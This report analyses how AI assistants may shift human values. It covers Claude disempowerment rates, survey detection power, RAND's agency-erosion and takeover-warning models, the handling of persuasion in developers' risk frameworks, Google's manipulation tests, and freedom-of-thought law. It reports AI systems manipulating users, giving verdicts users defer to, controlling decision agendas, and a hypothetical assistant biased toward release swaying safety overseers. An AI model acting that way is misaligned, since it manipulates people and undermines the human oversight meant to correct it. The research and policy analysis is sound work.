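| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across their life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

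The rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations involved software development, where these problems are rare. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

In the cases involving value judgements, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or what to think of someone they knew. Claude replied with confident verdicts, such as that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom disputed them. A rule against manipulation would probably not cover such conversations, because people were giving up their judgement voluntarily.

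The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600, but none of distorted value judgements. These results are not very reassuring, because a user had to recognise the problem and mention it in the same conversation. People can't report a shift in their values that they haven't noticed, and Buijsman and colleagues worry most about unnoticed shifts.

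Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so more people raising those subjects was not the only cause. New Claude models appeared at about that time, but the rise was too gradual for their release alone to explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or they may have sent fewer complaints about simple tasks as models got better at them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

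Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a value judgement or action had actually gone wrong. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

Training on such ratings could encourage the problem, so the researchers tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. Choosing the replies it scored highest on 360 artificial prompts did not much change the share of disempowering replies. Ordinary training may therefore not make the problem much worse, but it does not seem to fix it.

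The study has important limits. It covers only one provider, and other assistants attract different users and reply differently. The grading was automatic, and the main check on it was rather lenient. Claude Opus 4.5 came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers saw single conversations and did not follow the people who had them, so they could estimate how often people hand their judgement to Claude, but not what those people valued before or afterwards.

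### Surveys of values and of AI use

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about their values directly. The World Values Survey has run in many countries since 1981, in waves several years apart, and the European Social Survey has run roughly every two years since 2002. Both therefore have a baseline from before AI assistants existed. The questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues used in their experiment is more detailed, with 57 questions covering 19 values.

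A person's general ranking of values usually changes over years, but the values on their mind at a given moment depend on what they have just been doing. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which short interventions changed reported priorities by small to medium amounts. Asking people about their values can also change the priorities they report. A good survey would therefore ask whether people had used an assistant that day, and would add new participants in each wave to check whether repeated questioning had affected the earlier ones.

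*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) describes language models trained to predict the next wave of a survey from earlier answers in China and the United States and information about major events. Such forecasts could help show when a population's values depart from their expected course. However, a language model's forecast might share the slant that researchers were looking for.

Fewer surveys also record AI use, and most of those cover attitudes to AI itself. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that members of the public who used generative AI more often were more supportive of developing AI with subjective experience and less likely to think it dangerous. A Swiss survey, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), compared answers from before and after the boom. None of these projects follows the same people's general values and AI use for many years. Sharma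 and colleagues call for research that interviews users and follows them across conversations, but such a long-term panel is still only a proposal.

### What changes in language can reveal

Language is easier to track than values because people leave so much of it on record. ChatGPT has tended to overuse words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for such words in about 737,000 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. They compared each word's use with a forecast based on other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than forecast.

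They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a more modest change in 22 million words from conversational podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and 6 less common, while their synonyms barely changed as a group. The paper leaves open whether AI was the cause.

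After rising, the use of "delve" declined from mid-2024 and eventually fell below the forecast, while "showcase" and "boast" remained more common than forecast. By then many people recognised "delve" as a sign of AI writing, so they may have been resisting an influence they had noticed. But GPT-4o had also just become free to use, and people may have been seeing the word less.

None of these words expresses a moral view. They were also unusually easy to trace to AI, because researchers could identify the words that ChatGPT preferred and knew the day it was released. Yakura and colleagues describe the roughly 18 months when one distinctive model dominated as a rare opportunity for measurement. A gradual shift in values influenced by many changing models would be much harder to trace.

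Written language is weak evidence of what people think, because AI may have supplied the words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2025) compares papers with talks from the same machine learning conferences, and takes a first step towards a platform to monitor changes in language automatically.

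AI can also change what a text means. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models edit 86 student essays written before ChatGPT's release. The models changed the essays' meaning even when they were told only to correct the grammar. In a separate experiment with 100 people, heavy use of AI was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took a neutral position on whether money leads to happiness. Participants chose how much to use the AI, so those who used it heavily may have differed from the start. Still, public writing on a moral question could become more neutral without any writer changing their mind.

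An institution's standards can change in the same way. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews at a 2026 machine learning conference scored papers one point higher on average than human reviews did, and put less weight on clarity and significance. A survey of the reviewers' values might not reveal this shift.

### RAND's model of human agency

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, examines who has the power to decide, something value surveys do not measure. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A "decisive coalition" is a group that can settle a choice if its members agree, and it is minimal if it needs every member to do so. The model measures how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

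Imagine a hospital committee of five doctors that decides by majority vote. Any three doctors can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could reduce the doctors' power:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** the hospital automates some decisions and leaves fewer doctors with a vote.
- **AI enfranchisement:** the hospital replaces two of the doctors with AI systems. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one is entirely human.
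- **AI agenda control:** all five doctors keep their votes, but an AI chooses which treatments they consider.

Agenda control would be the hardest to notice because the doctors would not know which options the AI had left out. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) suggests looking for warning signs in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI has authority over. These signs can be ambiguous. Doctors might override an AI less often because they have stopped thinking, or because its recommendations have improved. A hospital could find out which by occasionally planting a wrong recommendation and checking whether doctors override it.

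The mathematical model exists, but RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would apply it to new AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions and testing whether an organisation could return to human decision-making. Those tests would be useful to a society that is putting off its most fundamental questions.

### How small a shift a survey can detect

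Suppose half the public thinks it is wrong to eat animals, and a survey puts the question to 10,000 randomly chosen people now and to another 10,000 some years later. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Under those standards, the smallest shift they can reliably detect is about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance:

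2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

To connect the shift with AI, researchers might compare 5,000 heavy users with 5,000 light users in each wave. They would then be comparing two changes, each estimated from smaller groups, so there is more room for chance:

2.8 × √(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

Heavy users would therefore have to move about 4 points further than light users. The table shows how long a steady drift would take to reach these thresholds.

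| Drift per year (points) | Years to detect a shift in the public | Years to detect a gap opening between heavy and light users |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 |

A drift of 0.2 percentage points a year would turn an even split into a 56% to 44% majority within thirty years. But two surveys could fail to detect the drift during the first decade, and might not show a link to AI until the end of the second decade.

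Surveying every year and fitting a trend to all the results would shorten the wait at that rate from 10 years to about 8, and from 20 to about 13. Following the same people would also help, since much of the chance variation comes from drawing different samples. If people's answers in the two waves had a correlation of 0.75, the same number of participants would be enough to detect a shift of 1 point instead of 2. Detecting a 1-point shift with separate samples would take about 40,000 people per wave.

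Real surveys do worse than these calculations suggest, because some people refuse to take part and the mix of refusers can change. Testing many values also produces false alarms. If researchers tested nineteen values at the 5% level, they would expect about one apparent shift even if nothing had changed. Surveys are therefore much better at catching sudden shifts than slow ones. It also makes sense to start early, because researchers cannot collect a baseline retroactively.

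### Whether AI caused the shift

Heavy users of AI already differ from light users, so a difference in their values is weak evidence that AI changed their values. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) looks for a link between AI use and attitudes to AI in an American survey by the Pew Research Center. It notes that a single survey cannot show whether using AI changes people's attitudes or their attitudes lead them to use AI, even after allowing for age, education and politics.

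Comparing changes over time removes constant differences between groups, but not differences in how the groups were already changing. If young people in cities use AI more and were already becoming less religious, researchers could wrongly attribute that trend to AI. Other events can also affect the comparison. Around the time of the Swiss survey, AI became much more prominent in the news and in parliament, so attitudes may have changed in response to the public debate rather than to people's own use of AI.

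Light users are an imperfect comparison group because AI can influence them too, through text that others wrote with it and through conversations with heavy users. If AI shifted both groups' values equally, comparing them would show no effect. The problem would grow as AI use became universal, and comparing users of different assistants would help little if the assistants were similar.

Companies could give a new model to randomly chosen users first, then survey the values of both those users and everyone else before the wider release. This would be good evidence of how the old and new models differ in their effects on users' values, at least over a few months. It would not show how decades of AI use had changed the values of the whole population.

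### Whether the shift was a loss

Even if researchers could show that AI had caused a shift in values, they would not know whether the shift was bad. Surveys of American values in the 1960s would have found growing approval of interracial marriage, which most people now consider moral progress. If the share of people who think eating animals is wrong rose from 50% to 56%, researchers could not tell from those figures whether people had weighed good arguments or absorbed an AI's slant.

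A survey could also ask people whether they know that their view has changed, why it changed, and what the best argument on the other side is. Researchers could compare the shift with deliberative polls, as *DeliberationBench* does for AI conversations. These checks would give some evidence of how people reached their new values, but would not prove that those values were better.

A measured shift in values is a reason to investigate rather than to push people back toward their earlier values, because treating the earlier figure as correct would lock in whatever people valued when monitoring began.

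### Monitoring without surveillance

A system that records what people value could also help someone change it. A government might use it to find dissenters, and a company might use it to find the people who are easiest to persuade. This objection is serious but applies less to surveys than to usage records. A survey needs only a few thousand people who have agreed to take part, whereas people who confide in an assistant usually aren't doing so to help researchers.

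Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to study conversations without reading them. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for each conversation, and the tool groups the answers into categories. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use the tool for their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data. The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in more than half of conversations but set the direction themselves in nearly three-quarters. This finding helps balance the cases in which users handed over their judgement.

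The privacy protection makes mistakes harder to find, because a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories and nobody can read them to check. The outside teams therefore tested their questions on WildChat, where the conversations are public, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results with Claude's users. The tool protects users from the researchers but not from Anthropic, which still holds the conversations and, unless the law requires otherwise, decides who may study them.

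To detect slow changes, researchers most need to follow individuals for years, but this would be more intrusive than studying single conversations. As a compromise, a panel of volunteers could answer questions about their values and share only a monthly count of their AI conversations by subject, calculated by software on their own devices. Researchers could then compare changes in values with changes in use without seeing any conversations. Volunteers might trust AI more or less than other people do, so researchers would have to check their answers against those of a random sample.

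## AI persuasion in catastrophic-risk frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers serious enough to hold back a model. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are on nearly every list, but companies disagree about persuasion. OpenAI removed it in 2025, a few months before Google added it. Listing persuasion helps determine whether a company tests for it before release and what the company does if the results are bad, but it doesn't prove that AI persuasion could be catastrophic.

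### Which frameworks include persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded its models on each from "low" to "critical", and could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. By April 2025, its recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

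OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer includes persuasion as a risk category. OpenAI says that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria. These require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec, by banning the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

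OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. Severity is the most likely, since a population could be persuaded to abandon its values without any deaths or financial losses. Persuasion could meet the last criterion even if the harm were slow, provided nobody could undo it.

OpenAI also has a list of "research categories" for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but still need study. Persuasion is missing from that list too. This omission is harder to defend, because one of OpenAI's grounds for including a capability is that it could weaken the safeguards against other dangers, and a model that could win over its human overseers would weaken those safeguards.

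Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A critical capability level is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably result in severe harm that would not have happened without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. The level covers only misuse, so an unintended slant would not count.

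xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation as one of seven risk areas. Anthropic left persuasion out when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considered the capability too poorly understood for firm commitments.

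Lawmakers are also divided. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it, so Anthropic has agreed to assess manipulation even though its own policy does not cover it.

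California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks leaves out manipulation. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A shift in people's values over years would not qualify because it is not a single incident.

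OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with both sets of rules, includes manipulation again because of the Code. It sets out three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI does not yet estimate how likely or severe that harm would be. The company considers its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release is often a better remedy than testing before it.

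### How Google tests for manipulation

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a persuasion test. The company asked 610 people in the UK for their opinions on various topics. Some of them then talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Google compared how many people in each group changed their views, and how many were willing to sign a petition or give money to a related cause.

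Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had more influence than the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Neither model came near the "alert threshold", which Google sets a little below the critical level to give early warning.

A few months later, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. The odds are the number of people who changed their minds divided by the number who did not. A ratio of 3.6 means these odds were 3.6 times as high after a conversation as after the flashcards. The same ratio can describe quite different effects, depending on how persuasive the flashcards were.

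| Changed their minds after flashcards | Changed their minds after a conversation, at an odds ratio of 3.6 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 7% | 5 |
| 20% | 47% | 27 |
| 50% | 78% | 28 |

The model card does not give the odds ratio that would have triggered an alert, so outsiders cannot tell how much room was left.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, extended the test to 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro discussed public policy with some participants and investments or dietary supplements with others. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice.

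The results varied widely by subject and country. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health. When the researchers gave it a goal on that subject without telling it to manipulate, it was worse than the flashcards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A good result in one country or on one subject is therefore weak evidence about another.

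Google's framework counts only harmful outcomes, not the process harm that El-Sayed and colleagues wanted developers to take more seriously. A model that made people worse at reasoning but caused no other harm would not reach the critical level. The tests also avoid deeply held personal beliefs. King writes that people might be easier to influence in conversations about these beliefs, and that Google is still exploring how to test manipulation there ethically.

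### The arguments over classification

Supporters of including persuasion in these frameworks can argue that the harm could be widespread, because one popular assistant talks to a large share of a country's population. They can also argue that the harm may be irreversible, because people whose values have changed may approve of the change afterward.

The best argument for including persuasion in these frameworks is that it could undermine the safeguards against the other risks they cover. Every safeguard against a biological weapon or an escaped model depends on people who read the evidence and decide what to do. At OpenAI, an advisory group of senior staff reviews test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. If all of these people used the same assistant to summarise the results and talk through their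 doubts, and that assistant were persuasive and biased towards release, it could weaken every safeguard at once. No experiment has shown an AI doing this to a safety committee, and most participants in persuasion studies have been members of the public with little at stake, but the argument holds even if the AI has only a modest influence on a small number of people.

Opponents can reply that the effects measured so far are modest. A conversation about a presidential candidate moved Americans by 2 to 3 points, and eight weeks of covert argument had almost no effect. The harm would also be slow, which gives society time to respond. Google cites the "lower velocity of harm" and the viability of social defences as reasons not to recommend more costly security for manipulative models.

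Opponents also think that other rules fit the problem better. A company can ban political campaigns it detects on its service, and consumer law already covers deceptive selling. A catastrophe list that covered every serious harm would lose its purpose, and OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve.

The argument about modest effects is weaker than it seems, because these frameworks are meant to cover future capabilities. OpenAI defined "critical" levels for weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement before any of its models had reached them. Usage policies restrict what customers do with a model, but do little about a slant the developer unintentionally introduced in training. The argument about slow harm is more serious, though its strength depends largely on whether anyone can define a threshold for such harm.

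### Trying to write a threshold

A first attempt at a threshold might classify a model as dangerous if one conversation with it moves average opinion by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues found typical effects of about 9 points and estimated about 16 for a model that combined every persuasive feature, so this threshold would flag a model optimised for persuasion but not ordinary models. Testers would need to use the most effective prompts and training they could find, but developers already do something similar when they test models for weapons-related capabilities.

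The number depends on the topic, as the results for presidential candidates and psychedelic drugs showed, so the rule would have to specify a set of issues and countries. It should also require some of the effect to last, perhaps 5 points after a month. These additions would make the test slow and expensive, but still possible.

It is harder to connect the number to a catastrophe. In the Canadian experiment, conversations raised the share of people intending to vote for Mark Carney by about 5 percentage points. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, his national share would rise by half a point, which could decide a very close election but not most others. With the same model, the effect on an election depends on how close the race is and how many people have the conversation, and a developer can't learn either from a laboratory test. It also matters whether the company uses the model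 to persuade people openly or covertly.

The rule also fails to distinguish manipulation from other persuasion. An assistant that moved people 15 points with accurate, relevant facts would fail, while one that manipulated people ineffectively would pass. Counting manipulative techniques instead does not solve this. Akbulut and colleagues found such techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, in 30.3% of replies when they told the model to use them and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. On public policy, the version that used more of them was not significantly more persuasive. Neither the number of techniques nor the change in opinion shows how much of a model's influence comes from manipulation.

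Adding an accuracy test would partly solve this problem. A rule could apply to models that move opinion by 15 points and get more than a fifth of their factual claims wrong. It would probably cover the most persuasive systems that Hackenburg and colleagues built, in which about 30% of claims were inaccurate, and it would exempt an honest teacher. But it would miss an assistant that made only true arguments and always argued for the same side.

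Even this version misses harm that accumulates. A model that moves opinion by 9 points per conversation stays below a 15-point threshold however many years people talk to it. Lowering the threshold to 5 points would catch nearly every current assistant, so it would no longer distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones. A threshold for one conversation doesn't account for how often people have such conversations, whether the effects fade between them, or whether other assistants move opinion in the same direction.

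Published results are good enough to set a level of persuasion at which a company should investigate further, but not the level at which slow harm becomes catastrophic. Other risks in these frameworks are not defined much more precisely. OpenAI's "high" level for AI self-improvement is a model as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says it does not try to calculate the harm from automated AI research because the scenarios are too abstract and uncertain. If companies can track that risk without a precise threshold, they could do the same for persuasion.

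### What a place on the list changes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework fully classifies cybersecurity risk, so an alarming result triggers set requirements. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the "high" level, OpenAI may continue development but must have safeguards in place before release. The framework sets no consequence for an equally alarming result on persuasion.

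At Google, a model that passes the alert threshold for manipulation prompts a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, Google must write a safety case, which is a documented argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release. No published Gemini result has triggered these steps for manipulation. Results from Google's cyber tests have passed the alert threshold for that domain, which led to extra testing and continued safeguards.

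Classification lets a company delay a model, but the company still decides whether to do so. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its advisory group. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that a release adds little danger if similar models are already available with few safeguards. That reasoning could excuse releasing almost any persuasive model, since small models that anyone can download can be persuasive too. It works particularly poorly for a harm that many providers cause together, because each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small.

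Classifying manipulation as a catastrophic risk does not guarantee that a developer's models will behave well. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models tried to persuade people on harmful subjects when asked. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried when the subject was plainly harmful, an improvement on earlier models, while Gemini's record got worse. At the time, Google was the only one of the three developers with a critical level for manipulation. The results suggest that ordinary safety training can matter more to a model's everyday behaviour than whether its developer classifies manipulation as a catastrophic risk. They do not show that Google's level is useless, because the study measured willingness to persuade and the level concerns ability.

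### A harm that builds up over decades

There is a good case for including persuasion in catastrophic-risk frameworks where the harm would be sudden. A model that could talk officials into a disastrous decision, or swing a close election in its final week, might do its damage before a court or a usage policy could respond. Testers can look for those abilities before release, and a company could reasonably hold back a model that had them.

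These frameworks are poorly suited to addressing a slow shift in values. They assess one model at a time, whereas the shift would build up across dozens of models from several companies. Surveys might take a decade or more to detect it. By then, the models that started it would be long out of use, and it would be too late to delay their release.

Opponents are therefore right that a test before release is the wrong main safeguard against this kind of harm, but that does not justify companies leaving it off their lists of tracked risks, since a shift in values may be as hard to undo as anything OpenAI tracks. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release suits a slow harm better, but its examples are influence operations and other coordinated campaigns, and drift among ordinary users has no comparable culprit to find. To detect drift, a company would have to follow changes in users' values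 and reasoning over several generations of models. It would also have to decide in advance what result would oblige it to investigate or to change a model already in use.

Both companies could fit such a commitment into their existing frameworks. OpenAI could make persuasion a research category, which would oblige it to develop better measurements. Google could add a "tracked" level for persuasion, since it already uses these levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though so far only for weapons, misalignment and AI research. Either option would be more honest than a precise catastrophe threshold that nobody can justify. But neither would reveal a shift that every provider had contributed to slightly, because each company has data only on its own users. Detecting such a shift would take a regulator or independent researchers with data from all the providers.

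## Freedom of thought, mental integrity and neurorights

Human rights are harder to remove than a company's own policy, which the company can rewrite to drop persuasion from its list of dangers. One of these rights, freedom of thought, has an inner core to which the law allows no exceptions. But courts have hardly ever applied the right, and it is uncertain whether it protects anyone from an AI assistant. Scientists and lawyers have also proposed "neurorights", new rights for the brain and mind, but most of these concern devices rather than conversation.

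### The part of the right that has no exceptions

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that most countries have joined, gives everyone "freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, uses almost the same words. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), an authoritative interpretation of Article 18, extends the right to thought "on all matters", not just religious ones.

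Both articles protect holding a belief more strongly than acting on it. A government may restrict a religious procession if the law provides for this and public safety requires it, but not the belief behind it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) describes the right to hold a belief as "absolute and unconditional", so a state can never dictate what people believe or coerce them into changing their minds. The UN Human Rights Committee likewise allows no limits on freedom of thought, and states cannot suspend it even in a national emergency.

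The guide explains that limits exist because one person's religious practice can affect other people. A private belief affects nobody else, so there are no competing interests to weigh against it. The drafters of the European Convention also had recent history in mind. *The right to freedom of thought under the European Convention* (Benziger, 2024) quotes Pierre-Henri Teitgen, who proposed adding thought and conscience to the text to protect people from police methods that deprive suspects of control over their own minds.

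People also used to assume that governments could not control thought. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) quotes a US Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1942 that even the most tyrannical government was "powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". If that were true, an absolute right to freedom of thought would not restrict anyone, because nobody could violate it. As AI gets better at changing minds, such a right might forbid more uses of it.

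Roberts (2023), in a book on Article 9, disputes that there is or should be a clear line between an inner realm that is protected absolutely and an outer one where protection can be limited. Conversations with AI assistants blur that line further, because people type half-formed thoughts that they might not share with anyone else.

### Privacy, punishment and manipulation

In a 2017 article published by Doughty Street Chambers, the lawyer Susie Alegre draws three claims from the right to freedom of thought: people may keep their thoughts private, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, and nobody may manipulate their thoughts. The fullest UN account is *Freedom of thought* (2021), a report Ahmed Shaheed wrote as the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief. Shaheed adds a possible fourth claim, that states must create conditions in which people can think freely. It is unclear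 what this would require, and some people he consulted feared that governments would use it as an excuse to control information.

All three of Alegre's claims could arise when someone uses an AI assistant. Suppose a man uses one to work through doubts about his religion. Some lawyers argue that diaries and search histories are extensions of thought, and on that view a government that demanded his chat records would be forcing him to reveal his thoughts. Shaheed is cautious about this argument because it would give absolute protection to some forms of expression that the right to privacy already protects to a lesser degree. A government that punished the man for beliefs it inferred from the records might violate his freedom of thought even if the inference was wrong.

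The claim against manipulation matters most for epistemic autonomy. Shaheed distinguishes manipulation, which works through a person's psychology, from coercion by threats and from direct changes to the brain. He suggests four factors for judging whether an influence is manipulative. The table applies them to the imaginary assistant from earlier in the report, which spent a year giving users true but one-sided arguments against eating animals.

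| Factor | Question | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Did people agree freely, knowing what they were agreeing to? | They agreed to use it, but not to its campaign |
| Concealment | Would a reasonable person notice the intended influence? | Probably not, since they see the arguments but not the aim |
| Unequal power | Does the influencer use greater power to promote one view? | Yes, through its skill and its choice of arguments |
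| Harm | Does the influence harm people, or aim to? | This depends on whether eating animals is wrong |

Three of the four factors count against the assistant, and some commentators Shaheed cites think harm is not essential. On this test, true arguments could violate freedom of thought. But the factors are suggestions for judging individual cases, and their weight varies. For example, Shaheed thinks unequal power might matter most when a company filters what children see online, while a claim against a parent might require proof of harm.

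### A right with almost no case law

According to Shaheed, more than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought. Yet he quotes the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, who calls it "the only human right without any real application". The Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the Covenant, has twice declined to consider the right because it had already found a violation of freedom of expression. The European Court has also avoided considering it. The Court's guide reports a steady rise in Article 9 cases over the past fifteen years, but attributes the rise to the growing importance of religion in public debate.

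Benziger found only one European case that decided whether something counted as a thought. In *Salonen v. Finland* (1997), the authorities had refused to register the name two parents wanted for their child. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Court, accepted that the parents' wish was a thought but dismissed their complaint, partly because they could still call the child by that name. In *Angeleni v. Sweden* (1986), atheist parents objected that religious lessons would bring their child into "the Christian way of thinking". That complaint was closer to a claim of manipulation, but the Commission considered only freedom of religion.

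Spain's Constitutional Court has ruled on a practice closer to AI persuasion. Shaheed reports that it considered political microtargeting, the use of personal data to tailor messages to individuals, a threat to "ideological freedom". Scholars interpret this as a mixture of freedom of thought and freedom of opinion.

The European Court also requires beliefs to reach "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance" before Article 9 protects them. This excludes the half-formed views that an assistant can probably influence most easily. Rinaldi (2026), in *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, therefore argues that Article 9 should protect the process by which people form beliefs and political judgements. Benziger agrees that such a threshold makes no sense for thoughts. She also asks whether freedom of thought can support a case by itself or only strengthen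 a claim under another right, which the case law has not yet clearly settled.

### Mental integrity

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity". Some scholars interpret this as a right against significant nonconsensual interference with the mind, including manipulation, but Shaheed notes that the relevant courts have not yet said whether they agree.

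This right is not absolute, which may make it more useful. Courts can weigh an interference against the reasons for it, so they can interpret the right broadly without outlawing ordinary persuasion. In MediaLaws' *When the brain is the target*, the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero applies the right to chatbots and social networks that are addictive or worsen mental illness. He accepts that it needs a threshold, because many everyday stimuli affect the brain. But he thinks addiction clearly crosses that threshold, as does mental illness that worsened until someone died.

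That threshold would protect some of the people whom AI assistants harm most. It would be much less useful against a slow shift in values, since an assistant may gradually change someone's moral views without harming their health. The Charter also binds only EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

### Rights for the brain

The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno set out four neurorights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017). Cognitive liberty would let people decide for themselves whether to use technology that alters the mind. Mental privacy would protect information about their brains, and mental integrity would protect against harmful interference with the brain. Psychological continuity would protect their sense of being the same person over time, which a brain implant might disrupt.

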